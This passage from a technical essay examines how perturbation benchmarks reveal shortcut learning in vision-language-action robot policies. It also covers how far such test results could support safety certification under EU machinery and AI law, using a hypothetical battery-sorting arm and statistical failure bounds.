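Distractor placement probably matters too. Few randomly placed objects will land right beside the target, and an average over all of them can hide the few that cause failures. The CSIRO team instead put every distractor near the target.

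Differences in training data may explain part of the CSIRO result. The CSIRO policies were trained only on clean scenes, whereas LIBERO's scenes already contain objects irrelevant to the task. Earlier training on large robot datasets doesn't seem essential for tolerance, since WorldVLA started from a model of images and text.

The choice of measure also affects the comparison. LIBERO-Plus counts a trial as a success even if the robot touches a distractor before completing the task. PerturBot counts wrong choices in its distractor trials, which can reveal an attraction to distractors that a success rate would partly hide.

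VLAs therefore do not always tolerate added objects. Even a single added object lowered success in LIBERO-MOR, although that benchmark's figures are hard to trust. A direct test of the memory explanation would put the same distractor at the same distance from the target, first with the target in its usual place and then with it somewhere new. If the policy tolerates distractors because it remembers target locations, the distractor should lower success more when the target is somewhere new.

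### Semantic matching and physical skill

In the position paper *Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*, Taozhao Chen, Ian Manchester and Huaming Chen (2026) raise the broader objection that success rates can't show which ability a policy has gained. They divide a VLA's work into semantic mapping, which identifies the objects and the requested task, and physical action decision, which selects a movement that suits the objects' mass, friction and shape, as well as the robot's own body.

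If $z^{\text{sem}}$ stands for the first kind of information and $z^{\text{phys}}$ for the second, they argue that VLA research relies on an untested assumption:

$$\pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}}, z^{\text{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}})$$

The paper questions whether knowing what things are is enough to decide how to move, because vision-language models learn from still images and text, which don't record what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object. For example, two cups can look identical but have different weights.

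A rise in success from 60% to 80% could mean that a policy recognises more objects, handles them better, or faces test scenes closer to its training data. The position paper gives an example in which RT-2 approached the right object, a pen, but could not control it as it rolled. RT-2's developers attributed such failures to the limits of their robot data. Chen, Manchester and Chen accept that this is plausible but note that the evidence doesn't rule out a failure of the underlying assumption.

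An object that is new to the robot dataset may be familiar to the model from web images, so good performance on it doesn't show where the ability came from. Training a vision-language model to output actions may also destroy its ability to recognise impossible requests, and a benchmark with only possible tasks can't detect that loss.

The paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. The paper shows that ordinary success rates can't settle the question and proposes tests that could. It also says that static images and text cannot in principle provide the physical information, however much data there is. That is too strong, because text contains many statements about which materials are heavy or slippery. VLAs also train on robot demonstrations, in which people adjust their movements to the objects they handle.

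Controlled variation addresses the semantic half of the objection fairly well. LIBERO-CF records contact with the requested object separately from success. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) likewise scores intention separately from success. Most policies built on vision-language models had the correct intention in 80% to 100% of cases, but completed far fewer tasks.

This seems to contradict LIBERO-CF, where OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 touched the requested object in only 4.7% to 30.8% of rollouts. But LIBERO-CF gives each instruction in a scene where the policy was trained to do a different task. A policy that can identify the right object when no learned task competes with the instruction may still repeat a learned task when one does.

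The physical half is less settled. LIBERO-RIG comes closest to settling it, because some of its faults require different commands while the scene and instruction stay the same. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 91.0% success when commands were up to 50% too strong or too weak and 87.2% with worn or oversized gripper pads, compared with 96.6% normally.

These results do not show physical reasoning either. If a weak command leaves the gripper short of the cup, the next image shows the remaining gap and the policy moves the gripper again, so it can succeed without detecting the fault. A stricter test would use a property that matters on the first attempt, such as how slippery a glass is, which affects how firmly the gripper must hold it.

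Chen, Manchester and Chen suggest instructions such as "pick up the heavier cup". The tester would check which cup the robot chooses, then how it handles that cup. None of the eight cases varied an object's mass or friction in this way. The proposed test would need its own control for missing information, because an image doesn't show which of two identical-looking cups is heavier. The robot would have to lift both first, and a policy that receives only the current image would have no record of the result.

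Editing a finished policy's input cannot show where an ability came from. Tracing its origin requires controlled changes to the training, such as Gerigk and colleagues' replacement of SmolVLA's vision-language model. Jang and colleagues showed that policies act on impossible instructions, but they did not show that training on robot actions caused this. A tester would have to give the same instructions to the original vision-language model to find out.

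### What a pass shows

Passing a test shows that a policy coped with the tested changes at the tested sizes, but cues that nobody varied could still mislead it. D'urso and colleagues retrained a policy on one kind of visual change at a time. Each version improved on the kind it was trained on, and sometimes on others, but still had a success rate of zero in at least one of the 22 conditions. A policy that has learned to ignore distractors could therefore pass a distractor test and still fail completely under another visual change.

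Developers can also train for a published test. Results that Liu and colleagues collected for RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, show how much this can matter. The benchmark's randomised scenes vary textures, lighting, clutter, table height and the wording of instructions.

| Policy | Randomised scenes, after training on such scenes | Randomised scenes, after training on clean scenes only |
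|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 1.9% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 46.0% |

Training on varied scenes is a sensible way to make a robot more robust, and the first column is a fair measure of how well it worked. But that column doesn't measure how the policy would handle a kind of variation it wasn't trained on. Fast-WAM beats π0.5 by 15 points in the first column and loses by 44 in the other.

OFT-Plus shows the same problem across two benchmarks. Its training on altered scenes put it about ten points above OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, but its average over LIBERO-RIG's eleven settings was only 3.5 points higher. All of that gain came from the three main-camera settings.

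A benchmark can lose value even if nobody trains on it, because developers who keep whichever version of a policy scores best gradually fit the policy to the test. Cui and colleagues publish the exact settings for every LIBERO-RIG episode, which lets others repeat their results but also makes such fitting easier. Testers could publish some edits for comparison and keep others private, or choose new pairings of familiar cues after training has finished.

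How a benchmark combines its scores affects what developers improve. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows LIBERO-PRO's official protocol, averaging each suite's success rates under changes of appearance, position, wording and task. Nothing suggests that its developers trained for the test, but the average is easy to misread. A policy that always repeats one memorised routine might score 95% with a new appearance or new wording and zero with a new position or task, for an average of 47.5%. A policy that succeeded about half the time under every change would get nearly the same average, although it responds to the task much better. Showing the four results separately, as the paper also does, prevents this confusion.

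### Whether simulated results predict real ones

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but the same kinds of failure also appear on real robots. Xing and colleagues saw policies follow the camera view in both settings, and Fang and colleagues saw policies fall back on familiar tasks in both.

Failure rates and rankings carry over less dependably from simulation to physical robots. In LIBERO-Plus, camera changes did far more harm than new backgrounds in simulation, but the two were equally harmful in the small physical test. Zhang and colleagues' memory-based policy usually chose the correct tray in simulated paired tests, but a retrained version rarely did so on a physical robot. Neither comparison isolates the effect of simulation, because the tasks and trained policies also differed.

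Majumdar and colleagues come closest to a direct check, since their rankings of conditions agreed fairly well with success on a real robot. But they used edited photographs instead of a physics simulator, so their result doesn't show that simulated rollouts would predict as well.

A tester can correct a simulated estimate with a small number of real trials. Suppose the tester runs $N$ scenes in simulation only and another $n$ scenes both in simulation and on the robot. If $\bar{s}$ is the simulated success rate and $\bar{r}$ the real one, the corrected estimate is

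$$\hat{r} = \bar{s}_N + (\bar{r}_n - \bar{s}_n)$$

For example, a policy might succeed in 600 of 1,000 simulated scenes, or 60%. In 40 matched scenes, it succeeds 24 times in simulation and 18 times on the robot. Its success rate in those scenes is 15 percentage points higher in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 15 points, or 45%.

The 40 real trials alone would also give 45%, with a standard error of about 7.9 points. Adding the simulation can make the estimate more precise, depending on how closely the matched outcomes agree. If the only disagreements are six scenes where the robot fails in reality but succeeds in simulation, the standard error falls to about 5.9 points. If the real and simulated outcomes are unrelated, it rises to about 11 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulation.

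A perturbation test needs this correction separately for the original and edited scenes. A simulator might predict ordinary grasps well but render shadows badly, so its results would be misleading when the edit changes a shadow. Real trials of the original scenes alone would not reveal that error.

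## How far the results could support certification

Industrial robots usually rely on safety functions separate from the program that directs their work to avoid injuring people. For example, a laser scanner stops the arm when somebody comes close, and a monitored limit keeps its speed down. If a learned policy reaches for the wrong cup, the scanner still works and the mistake only wastes time. An assessor therefore has to ask first whether a shortcut in the policy could hurt anyone.

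The results could support certification if the policy itself performs a safety function, such as slowing the arm when a hand appears in the camera image, or if choosing the wrong object or place is dangerous. Consider a hypothetical arm at a recycling plant that picks items from a bin, puts lithium batteries in a fireproof box and drops everything else on a belt leading to a shredder. A battery on the belt could start a fire, and a safety scanner that only detects people would not prevent it. If nearly all the batteries in the demonstrations had orange labels, the policy might be sorting by label.

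The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the tool and the objects the robot handles. The second part now includes the guidance on robots that share a space with people, previously a separate document. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the same arm can be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. The standard has no test for shortcuts in a learned policy.

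### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but some categories require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. These include safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". The same rule covers these systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. The notified body then assesses only the embedded system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

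The battery-sorting policy would fall into this category only if it ensured a safety function. Otherwise the manufacturer would assess it as part of the whole machine, but the general requirements would still apply. Under the Machinery Regulation, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a machine must not drop or eject what it holds. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer who found that the policy sorts by label would therefore have to address the fire risk, even if no notified body examined the policy.

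Most robot policies stop learning before they are deployed, and people disagree about whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells AI assessments, argues that it does, because the model learned its behaviour even if its parameters no longer change. In *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), the Austrian trade association Metalltechnische Industrie excludes fully trained AI from the category, citing recital 55 in the law's explanatory introduction.

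That recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can't learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so it meets only half of the description. The preceding recital in the Machinery Regulation justifies outside assessment by citing features such as opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks also have. But the Regulation's rules on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during a machine's life, which suggests change after the sale. DGUV Test, a German testing organisation, also distinguishes systems with fixed behaviour from those that keep learning in use.

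Official guidance has not settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is drafting the European Commission's guide to the new law. In April 2026, the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. In November, the compliance firm IBF Solutions wrote in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the group had still not fully approved its draft on the subject. The Commission's guide will not be binding in any case, as the Commission confirmed in its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

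Whether a policy is frozen or still learning matters less for shortcuts than it does in law. The policies that Xing, Fang and their colleagues tested were not learning during the tests, yet they still relied on camera views and familiar scenes instead of following instructions. A frozen policy is easier to test because its parameters don't change, but it is no less likely to have learned the wrong cue.

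### The 2026 change to the AI Act

Until July 2026, machines with high-risk AI were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements of the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where those requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

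The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk. To be high-risk, an AI system inside a machine must be a safety component, and the product must require a third-party assessment. The AI Act defines safety components more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Its definition includes any component meant to prevent or reduce a risk and any component whose failure endangers people or property.

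The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the July change, illustrates the second possibility with a household gas appliance. Software that makes the appliance's combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, the battery-sorting policy would probably be a safety component even if its manufacturer described it only as a way to automate sorting.

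The policy might still not be high-risk, even though its mistakes could start a fire, because the arm may not need a third-party assessment. The category for machine learning covers systems that ensure safety functions, and a sorting policy may not do that. If it doesn't, and the machine doesn't require outside assessment for another reason, only the manufacturer would be obliged to look for shortcuts.

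Technical standards offer little help so far. DGUV Forum, a German occupational safety magazine, describes certifying AI in machine protection as complex and in need of new methods. It names ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, as an early publication in the field. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to go further by setting requirements for AI in safety-critical functions, but it is still in development, according to the certification company TÜV SÜD. In August 2026, EUROGIP noted that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

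An amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* allows manufacturers to use AI Act standards for this purpose until machinery standards exist. But none of these rules or published documents specifies how many perturbation tests a robot policy must pass.

### An assurance case for the sorting arm

When there is no fixed test to pass, a manufacturer can present its reasoning as an assurance case, which consists of a safety claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting them. The main claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the argument divides it into smaller claims that an assessor can check.

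The main claim for the recycling arm might be that it injures nobody and almost never causes a shredder fire under the plant's stated operating conditions. The argument is that a scanner protects people, the policy keeps nearly all batteries off the belt, and a separate detector stops the belt if it finds one the policy missed.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a perturbation test can add |
|---|---|---|
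| The arm stops before it can hit a person | Analysis and tests of the scanner and brakes | Nothing, because the policy plays no part |
| The policy doesn't sort by label colour | Trials with batteries and harmless items that have swapped labels | **Direct support** |
| No other cue misleads the policy | Varied trials and records from operation | **Cannot establish this**; it can only check suspected cues |
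| The policy puts fewer than one battery in 1,000 on the belt | Random trials with the plant's actual waste | Shows which items deserve extra trials, but gives no overall rate |
| The detector finds batteries that the policy misses | Tests of the detector | Supplies difficult items to test it with |
| The plant runs the version that the manufacturer tested | Software records | Nothing |

In the label test, a tester would put an orange label on a tin and remove the label from a battery. If the arm then puts the tin in the fireproof box and the battery on the belt, the policy is very likely sorting by the label. If the arm sorts both correctly over many trials, the manufacturer has good evidence that label colour alone doesn't cause sorting errors, but the policy could still be using the battery's shape or its position in the bin.

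A failure would count against the safety case whether a shortcut or poor vision caused it, because a battery on the belt is equally dangerous whatever the reason. The cause does matter when engineers choose a repair.

The detector greatly strengthens the case if its errors are unrelated to the policy's. If the policy misses one battery in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 100, together they would then miss one in 100,000. But if the detector is a second neural network trained on similar pictures, it might also rely on orange labels. It would then tend to miss the same batteries as the policy, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 1,000. An X-ray or magnetic sensor would be less likely to miss the same batteries. A perturbation test can check this directly by running the detector on the items that the policy gets wrong.

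### What a run of successes proves

The claim about one battery in 1,000 needs a count of failures. Suppose a tester takes batteries at random from the plant's waste and the arm sorts every one correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

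If an arm completes 50 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. An arm with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 50. For larger tests without a failure, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
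|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A manufacturer who plans for 3,000 trials and sees one failure can't discard that failure and continue. If the plan allows for one failure from the start, the test needs about 4,740 trials to reach an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

Small tests are much better at disproving a low failure rate than at confirming one. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, 50 trials would include at least one failure only about 5% of the time, and two or more only about 0.1% of the time. PerturBot's robot picked the distractor in 10 of 50 trials, which is enough to conclude that its failure rate under those conditions is above 0.1%.

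Even 0.1% may be far too high. If the arm handles 100 batteries an hour, that rate would put one on the belt every ten hours. Robot safety functions often have to meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the rate from known component reliability, duplicate channels and automatic fault checks. Nobody has a comparable method for calculating how often a neural network will mistake a battery for a tin, which is a strong reason to keep the safety functions separate from the policy.

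### When the bound stops applying

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions in which the arm will work. Trials that repeat the same scene may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 60 arrangements of the bin, each repeated 50 times, and the arm either always succeeds or always fails in a given arrangement. The tester then has only 60 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 4.9%. π0.5 came close to this all-or-nothing pattern on LIBERO-PRO's swapped tasks.

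The second assumption can fail after the arm goes into use. Suppose 1% of the plant's batteries have no orange label, and the policy misses 5% of those and no others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and the arm has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a supplier then changes its labels and the share of batteries without an orange label rises to 20%, the failure rate becomes 1%. This is ten times the bound, although the policy hasn't changed and the tester made no mistake.

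A test with swapped labels could have revealed the weakness no matter how rare unlabelled batteries were at the plant. But the failure rate in such a test isn't an estimate of the failure rate in normal operation, because the tester chooses how often the difficult case occurs.

Bounding the failure rate in every condition takes many more trials than bounding the average. D'urso and colleagues used 22 visual conditions. If a policy passed 50 trials in each, the 1,100 successes would give an upper bound of 0.27% on its failure rate, but only for a workplace where all 22 conditions are equally common. The bound for any single condition would still be 5.8%. To show that even the worst condition has a failure rate below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure in each condition, or about 66,000 in all.

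Choosing the best of several results also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5.8%, and tests each one in 50 trials. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no failures. The developer can use those trials to choose a version, but should then test that version in new trials.

Retraining creates a new policy, and trials of the old one don't give a bound for it. Gerigk and colleagues trained three copies of π0.5 to avoid a shortcut, but one kept taking it, and testing either of the others would have been badly misleading about that copy. Even a small update therefore needs new trials, although engineers can reuse the old perturbation tests to look for shortcuts that have returned.

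Under the Machinery Regulation, retraining a policy is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective measures. A planned update therefore doesn't qualify. The risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, but the assessment can't contain test results for a policy that doesn't exist yet. A sensible plan would specify which tests each update has to pass before anyone installs it.

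### Spending more trials on the likely failures

Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on situations where the policy is likely to fail. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance and certification company DNV, describes one way to do this. The tester first fits a statistical model to earlier trials to estimate the boundary between success and failure. The tester then draws some new trials from the risky region and the rest from normal operation, and weights each result to correct for the extra risky trials.

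Let $p(x)$ be how often situation $x$ occurs in normal operation, $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the targeted trials, and $\alpha$ the share of trials that are targeted. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)}$$

In the battery example, an ordinary sample of 1,000 batteries would include about ten without labels and have a 61% chance of containing no failures. If half the trials are targeted at unlabelled batteries, about 505 of the batteries will have no label, and the policy will miss about 25 of them. Each failure has a weight of about 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is $25 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$, or 0.05%, which matches the true rate. Keeping some ordinary trials also limits the damage if the tester has guessed wrongly about where the failures are.

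Perturbation tests may be most useful in certification for showing testers where to look for failures. A swapped-label test can't give a failure rate, but it can show that the tester should examine unlabelled batteries. The tester can then weight the results to reflect normal operation, provided that someone knows how common unlabelled batteries are. If their true share is 3% and the tester assumes 1%, the estimated failure rate will be about a third of the correct figure.

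DNV applied its method to a car's adaptive cruise control and to a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and in both cases the method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing. Those systems are easier to describe than a robot policy that works from camera images. Distance and speed capture much of the danger when one car follows another, but no short list of numbers captures everything in a bin of waste that might mislead a neural network. The statistical model can find dangerous combinations only among the factors the tester has included.

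DNV states that the resulting guarantee holds only if the test set-up resembles the real system and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. This is a limitation, but stating the assumptions lets an assessor challenge them, which is harder when a manufacturer reports only that it ran many tests and saw no failures.

### The TÜV SÜD and QuantPi agreement

In October 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD and QuantPi, a German company that tests AI systems, announced a partnership to use statistical test results as evidence in conformity assessments. The companies say TÜV SÜD found QuantPi's AI test results to be of high quality and scientifically robust. QuantPi's chief executive said the agreement meant that a notified body for machinery had formally recognized QuantPi's evidence. The partners will focus first on robots and other "physical AI", and on regulated industrial uses.

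QuantPi says its platform describes an AI system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits. The platform treats the system as a closed box and needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. A manufacturer could therefore have a policy tested without revealing how it works, and the same procedure could cover very different models.

A closed-box test makes shortcuts harder to find because the tester does not see the training data, which can suggest which cues to test. In the recycling example, the demonstrations would show that nearly all the batteries had orange labels. A tester without access to the demonstrations would have to guess that labels mattered or learn it from failures. A manufacturer could also supply information about the training data, and an assessor could reasonably ask for it.

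The announcement doesn't give a required failure rate, a number of trials or results for any robot policy. It doesn't say how the partners will choose which operating conditions to sample, and the value of any bound depends heavily on that choice. Both companies sell testing services, so they have an interest in presenting AI safety as something their methods can measure. Still, a notified body's willingness to consider statistical evidence is significant, because TÜV SÜD notes that few established procedures produce AI test results suitable for conformity assessment.

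### Rare failures and unknown cues

The best argument for perturbation tests is that they find dangerous weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in about 97% of standard LIBERO rollouts but completes only 0.4% of the new tasks in LIBERO-CF. An assessor who saw only the first figure would badly misjudge the robot's response to a new instruction. A requirement to report both figures would add little work compared with thousands of trials on a real robot, and a manufacturer could repeat the test after every update.

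The main objection to perturbation tests is that they cover only the cues somebody thought to change, so a pass cannot be treated as proof of safety. Random trials under real conditions also include unknown cues, about as often as they occur in the plant, but can miss rare ones. If one battery in 10,000 has an unsuspected feature that always makes the policy fail, 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it. The 0.1% bound would still be correct, since this feature adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, but it would stop being correct if the feature became much more common.

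Random trials and perturbation tests each cover some of the other's gaps. Random trials put an upper bound on the total failure rate as long as conditions stay the same, and perturbation tests show which changes in conditions would be dangerous. Neither covers the risk that a policy relies on an unknown cue that is rare during testing but common later. That gap is hard to accept in a policy that performs a safety function, and current policies fail perturbation tests far too often to be close to certifiable for that role.

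The case is more promising for a task policy with independent protection behind it. With a reliable detector protecting the shredder, the recycling arm could sort 3,000 batteries in 30 hours of ordinary work, and the plant could count how many reached the belt. These trials would run under the plant's real conditions and continue when a supplier changed its labels. Engineers could also compare each battery the detector caught with those the arm sorted correctly, guess what had misled the policy, and test that guess by changing only the suspected cue.
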